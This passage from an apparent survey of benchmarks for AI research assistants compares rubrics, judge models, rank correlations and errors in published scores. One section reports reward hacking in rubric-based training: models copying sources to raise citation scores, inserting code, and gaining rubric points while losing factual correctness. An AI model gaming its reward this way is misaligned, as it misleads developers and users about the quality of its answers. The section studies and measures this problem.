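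An agent with web search could also find the benchmark's questions and rubrics, which Yifei and colleagues published online. The searches commercial agents run are private, so an outsider would have trouble telling whether this had happened.

Systems often cited sources from after a question's cut-off date, but this changed coverage by only about 1.3% on average, probably because a newer paper is unlikely to satisfy an item based on an older survey. The effect could grow as the surveys age, and Yifei and colleagues recommend that later users keep checking for it.

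### Training a model to score well

Developers now train research agents on rubrics similar to those in the benchmarks. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model answers each question several times, a judge model scores the answers, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. If the score is a poor measure of quality, the model can learn to raise it without improving its answers, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

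*DEEPRUBRIC* shows how closely such training can resemble a test. Half of the agent's training score comes from a rubric, and the rest comes from format, citation quality and use of search tools. The paper reports the agent's results on ScholarQA-CS2, ResearchQA and DeepResearch Bench.

Shao and colleagues tested how the choice of rubric affects the result of training. They took a model already trained on example answers and gave it 500 steps of reinforcement learning with one of three kinds of rubric. The general rubric was the same for every question and asked for a comprehensive, thorough, accurate and coherent report. The other two kinds were specific to each question. A language model wrote both, but searched first for only one of them.

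| Training | ScholarQA-CS2 | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 73.4 | 68.6 | 39.4 |
| One general rubric | 80.6 | 65.0 | 37.5 |
| Specific rubrics written from memory | 83.2 | 66.6 | 37.6 |
| Specific rubrics written after a search | 82.8 | 66.9 | 39.3 |

With the general rubric, the model gained 7.2 points on ScholarQA-CS2 but lost 3.6 on ResearchQA and 1.9 on DeepResearch Bench. A developer who reported only its ScholarQA-CS2 score would appear to have made a large improvement.

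The training resembled ScholarQA-CS2 more than the other two benchmarks, which probably explains much of the difference. All the training questions in this experiment came from OpenScholar users, as did the ScholarQA-CS2 test questions. The team's method also rewards good citations early in training. Citations make up half of the ScholarQA-CS2 score, but they count for little on ResearchQA and for nothing in RACE, the DeepResearch Bench score for report quality.

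The loss on ResearchQA is too large to be noise from rerunning the test. When the team generated two sets of answers with another model, scores on individual ResearchQA questions differed by about 10 points on average. Over the team's 776 test questions, differences of that size would typically move the overall score by about half a point. The loss is also surprising because GPT-4.1 mini judged the answers both in training and on ResearchQA. However, another training run could have turned out differently.

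#### Rubrics that change during training

Shao and colleagues designed DR Tulu's full training method to make reward hacking harder. For each question, the model writes eight answers, and a second model compares them and proposes new rubric items. Some items reward strengths that the existing rubric misses, while others penalise undesirable behaviour. The method keeps the new items that best distinguish between the eight answers.

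A system can raise its citation precision by copying retrieved text word for word, even if the answer is just a string of quotations, because a copied sentence is certain to match its source. An item that penalises copying removes this benefit. In a small demonstration, a model in training began to put Python code into a literature survey, and adding items that penalised the code made this less common.

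Penalties like these do not stop a system from inventing quotes. On ScholarQA-CS2, Bragg and colleagues discarded the quotes supplied by models without access to the literature, because invented quotes would probably have inflated those models' scores.

With the full method and about 4,000 training steps, DR Tulu's score rose from 72.3 to 88.3 on ScholarQA-CS2, from 68.5 to 75.7 on ResearchQA and from 39.0 to 45.4 on DeepResearch Bench. Better citation scores account for 11.3 of the 16 points gained on ScholarQA-CS2. The gains on the other two benchmarks suggest that the content of the answers also improved.

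Training scores still predicted benchmark results poorly. A version trained without the example answers earned the highest training score but did much worse on the benchmarks. Shao and colleagues suspect that the mismatch comes partly from reward hacking and partly from differences between the training rubrics and the benchmark rubrics.

#### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

The clearest evidence that rubric training can make answers worse comes from medicine. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on medical and science questions. Some of the questions came from ResearchQA, but the rubrics came from another collection. Three strong judge models then compared the trained model's medical answers with the original model's.

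The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. Without the rubric, they also scored the answers on a 7-point scale. The trained model gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness.

Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics may be responsible. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% concerned correctness or things to avoid. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. Coverage scores on ResearchQA and ScholarQA-CS2 have the same imbalance, although ScholarQA-CS2's relevance and citation scores partly make up for it.

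A weak training judge caused a separate problem. When GPT-4o mini was the judge, all three stronger judges rejected 39% of the medical rubric items it newly marked as satisfied early in training, and this later rose to 65%. With a more accurate training judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. A common mistake was to give full credit when an answer included only one of two things an item required.

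*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar effect in medical consultations. Two judge models working without the rubric chose the untrained model, one in about two thirds of comparisons and the other in nearly all.

These preferences all came from AI judges. In the ResearchQA study, judges without a rubric agreed with experts slightly less often than judges with one, so the rubric-free verdict could be wrong. The drop in factual correctness would still worry anyone who planned to use the answers.

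Developers can check for this problem during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores the model every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. If only the training judge's scores keep rising, the model is learning to exploit that judge.

### When the benchmark's makers also build systems

ScholarQA-CS2 builds its rubrics from the answers of systems it also tests, and Bragg and colleagues measured how much this helps those systems. For each of five systems, they made a new set of rubrics without that system's answers. Ai2's Scholar QA, Elicit and SciSpace lost an average of 2.5 points of coverage when their own answers were left out. OpenAI Deep Research and Perplexity lost less than a point, which could be due to chance.

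This bias has a small effect on the overall score. Coverage is a quarter of the total, so a 2.5-point difference in coverage changes the total by about 0.6 points. That can't explain why Scholar QA with tables beat OpenAI Deep Research by more than eight points in 2025, but it could change the order of two systems within a point of each other. Newer systems are at a disadvantage because none of their answers are in the pool. Having ten systems in the pool reduces this disadvantage. When Bragg and colleagues used only four, leaving a system out lowered its coverage by about 5 points.

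Annotators used some systems' answers when writing the original ScholarQABench rubrics, and *Ai2 Scholar QA* (2025) marks those systems' scores as inflated. The paper also found that more than 30% of the rubrics require background information that the question might not call for.

Ai2 also has an interest in the results, because it makes the ScholarQA-CS2 benchmark and the Scholar QA system and helped develop DR Tulu. Its researchers know how the benchmark scores answers, and the instructions for writing DR Tulu's training rubrics use the benchmark's labels, "answer critical" and "valuable". Any developer could do the same, since the benchmark's code is public, and there is no evidence that Ai2 trained on the test questions. Still, an Ai2 system's high score on ScholarQA-CS2 is weaker evidence of quality than an equally good result on another organization's test. The expert rankings in Hwang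 and colleagues' study support Scholar QA's score, but Ai2 ran that study too.

#### Judges that favour their own family

DeepResearch Bench used Gemini models both to write the reference reports and, until May 2026, to judge new ones. Studies of other tasks suggest that a Gemini judge may score Gemini's own reports too high. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), AI models judged medical answers that included their own. Every judge ranked its own answers too high, Gemini 3.7 Flash by about 1.2 places and Gemini 3.1 Pro by about 0.7. In *Caesar*, a Gemini judge gave agents from its own family 1.35 points more than the other judges did. Two Gemini agents scored about 16 and 26 on the same scale.

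A strict judge can also favor its own answers. One GPT model in the medical study gave its own answers lower marks than other judges gave them, but still ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers because it marked those even more harshly. RACE could be vulnerable to this bias because its score depends on how one report compares with another.

Rubrics reduce self-preference bias but may not remove it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found less bias with rubrics than in pairwise comparisons, but some remained even when the rubric items were fully objective. Using several judges reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), however, found no self-preference when the rubric included an answer key. It also found that judges did not reward length for its own sake. The RACE criteria contain no answers,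 so the finding of no self-preference may not apply to DeepResearch Bench.

The most direct evidence about DeepResearch Bench comes from its change of judge from Gemini to GPT-5.5. After the change, the lead of Gemini's 2025 agent over OpenAI's fell from 3.2 points to 2.2. The Gemini judge may have scored Gemini's agent slightly too high, but GPT-5.5 may just as well score OpenAI's too high, and the new cleaning step could also explain the difference.

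The new judge, GPT-5.5, is an OpenAI model, so a judge's bias toward its own company's systems could now favor OpenAI instead of Google. The two GPT judges in the medical study had the strongest self-preference, and ChatGPT Deep Research was within about a point of the leading official entries when GPT-5.5 scored it in September 2026. Rescoring the same reports with judges from several other companies would show whether ChatGPT Deep Research's position depends on the judge.

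There is little evidence of self-preference on the other two benchmarks. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the ResearchQA rubrics and also applies them, but the closely related GPT-4.1 had lower coverage than Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B when all three answered from memory. On ScholarQA-CS2, where Gemini 2.5 Flash is the judge, Scholar QA scored as well with that cheap model as with GPT-5. Self-preference could have contributed to this, but ReAct got its worst score with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

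## What do other benchmarks test that these leave out?

Some other benchmarks use researchers' votes instead of judge models, take their tasks from very recent papers, or deduct marks for false statements. One tests what a model does when studies disagree. Each covers something the four main benchmarks leave out, but several test only part of a research assistant's work.

### Votes from researchers

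SciArena (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ranks language models by which answers researchers prefer. A researcher asks a question, and the search system from Ai2's Scholar QA finds 30 relevant passages. Two randomly chosen models each write a cited answer from those passages. The researcher picks the better answer, declares a tie or rejects both.

In the first phase, 102 researchers cast 20,832 votes. Each had published at least two peer-reviewed papers, and their fields ranged from engineering and healthcare to the humanities. About a third of their questions asked for an explanation of a concept, and a quarter asked about the state of the art. When a second expert judged a sample of the pairs, the two experts agreed 82% of the time.

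Zhao and colleagues turn the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which finds the ratings that best fit all the votes at once. A tie counts as half a win for each side. The formula that converts ratings into expected win rates is the same as in the ResearchQA tournament. The table shows the top five models on 11 January 2026 and two lower-ranked ones.

| Model | Comparisons | Overall | Natural science | Healthcare | Humanities and social science | Engineering |
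|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1,076 | 1151 | 1185 | 1154 | 1118 | 1177 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 341 | 1126 | 1155 | 1072 | 1173 | 1138 |
| GPT-5 | 357 | 1123 | 1111 | 1122 | 1112 | 1134 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 215 | 1086 | 1064 | 1162 | 1111 | 1082 |
| GPT-5.1 | 200 | 1080 | 1161 | 1055 | 996 | 1077 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2,011 | 1019 | 960 | 1009 | 1031 | 1031 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2,112 | 830 | 874 | 815 | 848 | 791 |

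These ratings give o3 an expected win rate of 86% against Llama 4 Scout but only 54% against Claude Opus 4.1. With about 350 comparisons, a rating has a margin of error of nearly 40 points either way, so the order of the top three is uncertain. The ratings for single fields are much less precise. GPT-5.1 had only 200 comparisons across all four fields, so chance could easily explain why it did so well in natural science and so badly in the humanities.

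The voters seem to have paid attention to citations. More citations hardly improved an answer's chances of winning, but citations that supported the text helped and irrelevant ones hurt. Longer answers had an advantage, though it was only a little over half as large as in Chatbot Arena, a similar site for general questions.

SciArena doesn't test search, because both models receive the same passages. It also leaves out deep research agents, which have usage limits and, in some cases, no interface for automatic use. The ranking therefore shows which model writes the best answer from given sources. A product built on that model could still do badly if its search is poor.

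#### Can judge models predict the votes?

Zhao and colleagues also used the votes to test judge models. They took 2,000 pairs, 500 from each field, in which the researcher had chosen a winner, and asked each judge to pick the better answer.

The best judge, o3, agreed with the researchers on 65.1% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. GPT-4.1 mini, the ResearchQA judge, agreed on 60.5%, below the 71% it reached in ResearchQA's own study when it chose between answers directly. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that judges ScholarQA-CS2, agreed on 57.8%.

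This test was hard for the judges. The two answers drew on the same passages, so they probably differed less than answers from two complete research assistants would. The judges also had no rubric, and they couldn't check the citations because they saw only the question and the answers. Still, the results are a good reason not to replace the votes with a judge model's choices.

### Tasks from new papers

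*DeepScholar-Bench* gives a system the abstract of a recent paper and asks it to write the paper's "related work" section, which describes earlier studies on the subject. Fixed questions go out of date and can end up in a model's training data. To address this, an automatic pipeline collects newly accepted conference papers, so the benchmark can renew its tasks without paying experts to write them.

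The first version used 63 computer science papers from April to June 2025. A later version has 200 papers from more than 75 subject areas, including physics, biology and economics. In the main test, systems could search only the preprint site arXiv, and the team removed any result published after the paper in question.

The benchmark uses seven scores to compare each answer with the section the researchers wrote. The table shows these scores for OpenAI Deep Research and for DeepScholar-ref, the team's own system, running on GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.

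| Score | What it measures | OpenAI Deep Research (%) | DeepScholar-ref (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | How often a judge prefers its organisation to the human section's | 86 | 70 |
| Fact coverage | Essential facts from the human section that it includes | 39 | 31 |
| Source relevance | How relevant its sources are | 63 | 61 |
| Reference coverage | Important references from the human section that it finds | 19 | 15 |
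| Source prominence | How often other papers cite its sources, relative to the human section's | 12 | 1 |
| Citation precision | Citations that support at least one claim in their sentence | 40 | 94 |
| Claim support | Sentences that nearby citations fully support | 14 | 90 |
| Overall | Geometric mean of the seven | 31 | 29 |

OpenAI's agent had the highest overall score, 31%. That score is a geometric mean, which multiplies the seven scores and takes the seventh root, so one very low score pulls it down sharply. It therefore isn't the share of the task that the agent completed. The plain average of OpenAI's scores is 39%.

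The winner also depends on which scores are included. Without source prominence, the geometric mean would be about 51% for DeepScholar-ref and 36% for OpenAI. A researcher who wanted reliable citations would probably prefer DeepScholar-ref in either case.

The most useful experiment gave DeepScholar-ref the important references from the human section, so it no longer had to find them. Its fact coverage rose from 31% to 53%. Better searching would therefore help a lot, but the system still left out almost half of the essential facts even with the right papers.

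However, a related work section is a narrow kind of literature review. It is meant to show how one new paper relates to earlier work, and another researcher might cite different studies. The benchmark also needs new tasks over time, because a model released in late 2026 may have trained on the papers from spring 2025. Scores on newer papers, though, are harder to compare with earlier scores.

### Rubrics written by people

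Language models wrote most of the rubrics in the main benchmarks. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) has 2,593 rubric items, all written by people, for 101 requests on subjects from AI and history to consumer advice. One person drafted each request and its rubric, a second revised them with the first, and a third did a final review. The work took more than 2,800 hours.

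"Expert" here means someone with a strong background in science or technology who is good at designing tasks. The writers chose subjects they knew but did not necessarily specialize in. A rubric for a history question may therefore reflect what a well-informed reader wants more than what a historian would look for.

Each item has a weight from −5 to 5. Items with negative weights describe faults, such as a false statement or a digression, that lose an answer points. An answer gets full credit for satisfying an item and half credit for partly satisfying it. Its score is its total points divided by the sum of the positive weights.

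Suppose a request asks for an explanation of a medical treatment, and the rubric has these four items:

| Item | Weight | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how the treatment works | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Describes the side effects | 4 | Partly | 2 |
| Mentions the cost | 2 | No | 0 |
| Makes a false safety claim | −4 | Yes | −4 |

The answer scores 3 out of 11 (27%), but would score 64% without the false claim. Coverage scores on ResearchQA and ScholarQA-CS2 don't deduct points for false claims. However, a negative item penalizes only the mistakes its writer anticipated.

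Gemini Deep Research scored 67.7%, OpenAI Deep Research 66.4% and Perplexity's agent 56.6%. When Sharma and colleagues removed partial credit, the scores fell to 61.5%, 59.7% and 48.7%. *Dr.Credit* (2026), which trains research agents, uses the version without partial credit, so its results are not directly comparable with the scores that include it.

According to Sharma and colleagues, the agents fell short mainly because they missed requirements that the request implied but did not state, such as the side effects in the example, and because they listed findings without connecting them. These two categories made up 45 to 50% of the failures. However, implied requirements are one of the two largest categories in the rubrics, and a category with more items will usually have more failures even if each item is no harder. Most of the implied requirements that the agents missed were also optional.

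Sharma and colleagues had a language model expand and rephrase the human-written rubrics, and the judges' agreement with people dropped by 15 to 22 points. They conclude that automatic expansion can't replace expert work. The experiment does show that careless rewriting can change what a rubric item means, but it is weaker evidence about rubrics that a model writes from scratch, as in ScholarQA-CS2, because those have no human original to depart from.

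### FINDER: clearer requests and a list of failures

FINDER's prompts state what the user wants in detail, so agents aren't tested on whether they can guess it. For *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, the OPPO AI Agent Team (2025) had seven specialists add instructions on length, scope and format to the 100 short prompts in DeepResearch Bench. The specialists also wrote checklists, which Gemini 2.5 Flash helped refine. The final checklists have 419 items, about four per task.

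FINDER scores reports with RACE and FACT as well as the checklists, and a system's RACE and checklist results can differ greatly. Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model, had the lowest RACE score (30.1) but passed 67.5% of the checklist items, more than Gemini Deep Research (63.0%), which had the highest RACE score. A report can evidently follow most of the instructions and still be much weaker than the reference report.

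Some of the citation results look wrong. Perplexity's agent had a citation accuracy of 5.3%, compared with 90.2% in the original benchmark. The OPPO team suggests that harder prompts explain such low scores. But the agent also had 29 supported citations per task, so a typical report would need roughly 560 cited statements for the accuracy to be 5.3%. A problem with collecting or reading the citations seems more likely.

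The team also used about 1,000 reports to build a list of 14 kinds of failure. Five language models proposed the categories, and three specialists helped refine them. The six most common were:

| Kind of failure | Share of all failures (%) |
|---|---|
| Invented or unsupported content that looks professional | 19.0 |
| Too little information from outside sources | 16.3 |
| Shallow analysis | 11.1 |
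| Content that departs from the request | 10.7 |
| Misunderstood requirements | 10.6 |
| No checking of important or conflicting information | 8.7 |

The 19% in the first category is a share of failures, not of reports. The team calls this category "strategic content fabrication", but the reports show only that the content was unsupported, and an agent could produce it without any strategy. Misunderstood requirements and departures from the request together make up a fifth of the failures, yet the team concludes that agents do not struggle to understand their tasks.

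The list is useful to a developer because it separates problems that need different solutions. An agent that finds too little needs better searching, while one that invents a method needs a check on its writing. The scores based on the list are harder to use. For 100 tasks, the formula is:

score = 100 × cos(90° × failures / 100)

Twenty failures give a score of 95, and 50 give 71, so a system can score high despite many failures. Gemini Deep Research's reasoning score of 89.8 corresponds to 29 failures.

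### Facts from expert reports

*DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics that contain the correct facts, unlike the criteria in the original benchmark. For example, an item might require a report to state that small cities lose workers because the available jobs don't match the workers' skills, whereas a vaguer rubric would only require reasons for the loss.

The team began with 132 openly licensed reports and review articles by experts, on subjects similar to those in the original benchmark. For each one, a language model wrote a research task and a rubric. If the article satisfied less than 90% of the items on facts or analysis, the model started again. Annotators then corrected the rubrics, and specialists spent more than 400 hours reviewing them. The final rubrics contain 9,430 yes-or-no items, about 71 per task. A report's score is the percentage of items it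 satisfies.

| System, November 2025 | Finding information | Analysis | Presentation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research (o3) | 40.0 | 49.9 | 89.2 | 45.4 |
| Gemini Deep Research (Gemini 3 Pro) | 39.1 | 48.9 | 91.9 | 44.6 |
| Gemini Deep Research (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 34.9 | 51.9 | 90.2 | 42.0 |
| Perplexity Research | 33.1 | 44.5 | 79.3 | 38.6 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 23.0 | 35.9 | 86.1 | 29.9 |

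The systems presented their reports well but missed more than half of the information. Li and colleagues see this as a large gap between AI systems and human experts. The comparison is unfair because each rubric was drawn from the expert article it was used to score, so the article was bound to do well. A second expert writing independently on the same subject would also miss many of the 71 items. Measuring the gap would require scoring that second expert's report.

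*RubricAtlas* (2026) reduces dependence on a single article by identifying requirements that recur across several expert reports. It measures how complete a report's analysis is, and leaves assessing whether the arguments are valid to later work.

Agents can find the source articles online, as they can with the surveys behind ResearchQA. Li and colleagues told the agents not to use these articles, and gave no credit for an item if the report cited the source article. They acknowledge that this can't fully prevent leaks.

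The best scores are now above 50%. Mercor's *DeepResearch Bench II* leaderboard, which covers 130 of the tasks, lists a top score of 56.1%, and Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) report 61.95% for their agent, DuMate-DeepResearch. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* uses DeepResearch Bench II, ResearchRubrics and the original DeepResearch Bench.

#### Checking claims directly

A rubric can check only the facts it contains, while a report may make hundreds of other claims. In *DeepFact*, Huang and colleagues built a benchmark that tests whether claims in finished reports are true. Specialists each wrote six questions in their own field, collected reports from three research agents and chose from each agent the report they felt most confident about verifying. This selection should make the labels more accurate, but it may leave out the most obscure claims, where errors are hardest to notice.

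*DEER* also combines fact-checking with a 101-item rubric. *DRACO* (2026) starts from real requests to Perplexity's deep research agent, removes private details and makes the tasks harder. It scores factual accuracy, completeness, objectivity and citation quality in 10 subject areas, according to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026).

### When studies disagree

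A research assistant often finds studies that contradict one another, and a reader needs to know whether the conflict is real and which side has the better evidence. One simple test is HealthContradict, a set of 920 yes-or-no health questions, each paired with one document that supports the correct answer and one that contradicts it. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) uses it to test whether misleading evidence, or the order of the two documents, changes a model's answer. But the documents are general web pages, so the test is closer to an ordinary health search than to a review of research.

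*Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses scientific abstracts instead. Each of its 3,602 questions comes with two to four abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. Two reviewers checked every question and its reference answer. The table shows how often two recent models' conclusions matched the reference when the researchers told the models which kind of evidence they had and how to handle it.

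| Evidence | What a good answer does | Questions | GPT-6.1 Terra (%) | Gemini 3.6 Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The studies agree | Combines them | 1,440 | 96.4 | 92.3 |
| The studies seem to disagree, but tested different conditions | Gives the result for the condition in the question | 901 | 92.6 | 93.0 |
| The studies really disagree | Chooses the better-supported conclusion and mentions the opposing evidence | 780 | 19.1 | 33.9 |
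| The studies do not answer the question | Says so | 481 | 99.8 | 99.8 |

All eight models in the study did badly on real disagreements, scoring from 4.1% to 33.9%. According to the automatic diagnosis, 69% of the failed answers did not commit to a main conclusion, while only 1.5% failed because the model misread the abstracts. The models were told to choose, so listing both sides was at least a failure to follow instructions.

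It isn't always a failure of scientific judgement. One question asks how ANP, a hormone from the heart, affects renin, an enzyme that helps control blood pressure. Some of the rat studies found that ANP stimulates renin, and others found that ANP inhibits it. The reference answer is inhibition, but a physiologist might reasonably want more evidence than four abstracts before choosing.

The failures also include answers that chose a different conclusion with some support in the abstracts. These made up 42% of Gemini's failures, and counting them as acceptable would raise its score from 34% to about 62%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that other interpretations can have partial support, though the reviewers were supposed to keep only questions with one clearly stronger conclusion.

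The settings may also have hurt the models' performance. The team ran GPT-6.1 Terra with its step-by-step reasoning switched off and Gemini with as little reasoning as possible, though extra reasoning could help a model weigh evidence. The models also saw only abstracts, which often omit the details of method that would show which study to trust. A research assistant that could read the full papers and search for a later review might do considerably better, but this benchmark can't test that.

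## Do the benchmarks agree on which systems are strongest?

Only partly. ScholarQA-CS2, ResearchQA and DeepResearch Bench largely agree about which systems are weak, but they put the strong ones in different orders.

The best evidence comes from Shao and colleagues, who compared their own agent, DR Tulu, with other systems on all three benchmarks in late 2025. The table shows the seven finished systems that scored above 60 on ScholarQA-CS2, with their ranks in brackets. The ranks are more useful than the scores for comparing results across benchmarks because each benchmark uses a different scale.

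| System | ScholarQA-CS2 | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 88.3 (1) | 75.7 (3) | 45.4 (5) |
| Ai2's Scholar QA with Claude Sonnet | 87.7 (2) | 75.0 (5) | 36.1 (7) |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.6 (3) | 79.2 (1) | 46.9 (3) |
| GPT-5 with OpenAI's search | 74.8 (4) | 78.2 (2) | 50.7 (1) |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Google Search | 69.8 (5) | 74.3 (6) | 46.3 (4) |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 67.3 (6) | 75.3 (4) | 42.3 (6) |
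| GPT-5 with DR Tulu's tools | 61.1 (7) | 62.8 (7) | 50.3 (2) |

Scholar QA comes second on one benchmark and last on another. GPT-5 with DR Tulu's tools seems to do the reverse, but its score of 50.3 is probably a mistake.

The paper also lists this system's scores on the four dimensions of DeepResearch Bench: 26.7 for comprehensiveness, 21.3 for insight, 41.0 for instruction following and 29.4 for readability. No weighted average of these scores can be higher than 41.0. Their plain average is 29.6, and for the other six systems the plain average is within about half a point of the published total. The four scores for GPT-5 with OpenAI's search average 50.3, so someone may have copied that figure into this system's row by mistake. A low total would also fit this system's last place on the other two benchmarks.

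### How closely do the rankings match?

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. If d is the difference between a system's two ranks and n is the number of systems, the formula is:

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Between ScholarQA-CS2 and DeepResearch Bench, the systems' ranks differ by 4, 5, 0, 3, 1, 0 and 5 places, in the order of the table. The squares of these differences add up to 76, so the correlation is 1 − 456/336, or −0.36. If the doubtful score is actually 29.6, GPT-5 with DR Tulu's tools drops from second to seventh on DeepResearch Bench, and the five systems below it each move up one place. The squares then add up to 40, and the correlation becomes 0.29.

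| Benchmarks compared | As published | With 29.6 instead of 50.3 | Without that system |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 and ResearchQA | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| ScholarQA-CS2 and DeepResearch Bench | −0.36 | 0.29 | −0.14 |
| ResearchQA and DeepResearch Bench | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

One number in the published scores makes ScholarQA-CS2 and DeepResearch Bench appear to rank systems in opposite orders. The corrected correlation is 0.29, but it also depends heavily on individual systems. Excluding GPT-5 with DR Tulu's tools lowers it to −0.14, and excluding Scholar QA raises it to 0.60.

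Seven systems are too few for a firm conclusion. With seven, a correlation must be at least about 0.79, positive or negative, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and none in the table is that strong.

Some ranks also depend on small differences. On ResearchQA, only 1.4 points separate third place from sixth. When Shao and colleagues gave DR Tulu a different tool for reading web pages, its ResearchQA score changed by 0.8 points, more than half of that gap.

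A few results are consistent across the benchmarks, however. OpenAI Deep Research and GPT-5 with OpenAI's search both score higher than Gemini 3 Pro and Perplexity on all three.

Average scores can hide disagreement between benchmarks. Shao and colleagues compared DR Tulu with OpenAI Deep Research on four benchmarks, the fourth being HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions. OpenAI's agent scored higher on three of them, but DR Tulu's average was 0.7 points higher only because it led by 8.7 points on ScholarQA-CS2.

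### Why weak systems make the benchmarks look more consistent

Eighteen systems in the comparison have scores on both ScholarQA-CS2 and DeepResearch Bench. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.68, or 0.67 if the doubtful score is corrected. This is much higher than the correlation for the top seven, because the full set includes some systems that score poorly on both benchmarks.

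Search-R1 and ASearcher, for example, are small open models trained to find short answers. They scored below 30 on ScholarQA-CS2 and ResearchQA, and below 10 on DeepResearch Bench. Adding these two to the top seven raises the corrected correlation from 0.29 to 0.65, even though the benchmarks disagree about the seven as much as before. In Hwang and colleagues' expert study, including very different systems likewise made the judge look more accurate.

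The 18 systems are not independent. They include two versions of DR Tulu and three of WebThinker. DR Tulu's training data also included 1,000 examples built from Scholar QA's answers, so these two systems, which rank highest on ScholarQA-CS2, may answer in some similar ways.

With a correlation of 0.68, a developer could probably use any of the benchmarks to detect a very poor agent, but the correlation is little help to someone choosing between two good products.

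### Other problems with the comparison

Shao and colleagues reused many published results because testing each system would have cost a few hundred dollars per benchmark. All three of Perplexity's scores come from earlier work, as does OpenAI Deep Research's score on DeepResearch Bench. The judge for the older DeepResearch Bench scores was a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the new scores, the judge is listed as Gemini 2.5 Flash in one part of their paper and as a mix of Flash and Pro in another. Some of the score differences between systems may therefore be due to the use of different judges.

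The systems were also given different instructions on ResearchQA. Perplexity had a limit of about 250 words, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro with search were told to write a comprehensive report in several paragraphs. Perplexity's coverage rose by 9 points when it had no word limit, so the other two had an advantage if they wrote longer answers.

Three of the seven ResearchQA scores, those for OpenAI Deep Research, GPT-5 with OpenAI's search, and Scholar QA, come from only 100 questions, to save money. With that sample size, the margin of error is about three points either way, which could move Scholar QA from fifth place to third or sixth.

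A product name can also cover more than one version. OpenAI Deep Research scored 79.2 on ResearchQA here but 72.7 in Yifei and colleagues' original test, which used the cheaper o4-mini version. Its DeepResearch Bench score dates from spring 2025.

The ResearchQA and DeepResearch Bench scores in two other rows seem to have been swapped. The table lists Claude with search at 64.3 and 34.5, and Perplexity Sonar at 69.1 and 40.7. In the original papers, Claude scored 69.2 and 40.7, while Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning scored 64.3 on ResearchQA. The dimension scores in the Claude row average 41.0, which also fits 40.7 rather than 34.5. In a third row, the ResearchQA score of 68.5 for Gemini Deep Research originally belonged to Gemini 2.5 Pro with ordinary Google Search. None of these three systems has a ScholarQA-CS2 score, so leaving them out does not affect the correlations above.

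### Does credit for citations explain the disagreement?

Citations seem to explain a large part of it, because only ScholarQA-CS2 gives them much weight. The next table splits each ScholarQA-CS2 result into two halves, one averaging coverage and relevance and the other averaging citation recall and precision.

| System | Content | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 95.6 | 81.1 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 93.6 | 60.3 |
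| GPT-5 with OpenAI's search | 93.1 | 56.7 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 92.2 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Google Search | 90.7 | 49.0 |
| Scholar QA | 88.6 | 86.8 |
| GPT-5 with DR Tulu's tools | 84.1 | 38.1 |

On ScholarQA-CS2, the content scores span less than 12 points and the citation scores almost 49, so the order depends mostly on citations. Ranking the seven systems by citations alone gives the same order as the full score, except that the top two swap places. Scholar QA ranks first for citations but sixth for content, and its content rank is close to its rank on DeepResearch Bench.

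Leaving out the citation scores raises the corrected correlation between ScholarQA-CS2 and DeepResearch Bench from 0.29 to 0.68. If the doubtful GPT-5 row is excluded, the same change raises it from −0.14 to 0.49. ScholarQA-CS2's correlation with ResearchQA rises from 0.54 to 0.86, which makes sense because without the citation scores both benchmarks mostly measure coverage of a rubric.

These figures are still imprecise because they come from the same few systems. But the explanation also fits what the benchmarks are designed to reward, and a second case supports it. On ScholarQA-CS2, Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent, scored higher than Scholar QA on both coverage (89.5% against 88.1%) and relevance (96.4% against 89.1%). But it gave no citations, so its total was only 46.5, compared with 87.7 for Scholar QA. On DeepResearch Bench, where citations don't affect the score, Tongyi scored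 4.5 points higher than Scholar QA.

Part of the gap in citation scores comes from how systems present their evidence, so a better score does not always mean better research. DR Tulu and Scholar QA attach short passages from their sources, the format ScholarQA-CS2 is designed for. OpenAI Deep Research and GPT-5 with OpenAI's search give only links, so Shao and colleagues downloaded the linked pages and gave the text to the judge. Perplexity's older result had no source text. Without quotes, the most it could score was 50%, and it scored 47.3% for citation precision and 37.6% for recall.

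A researcher who has to check every claim might still prefer the systems that cite short passages, which are much quicker to check than long web pages.

### Do the sources and subjects matter?

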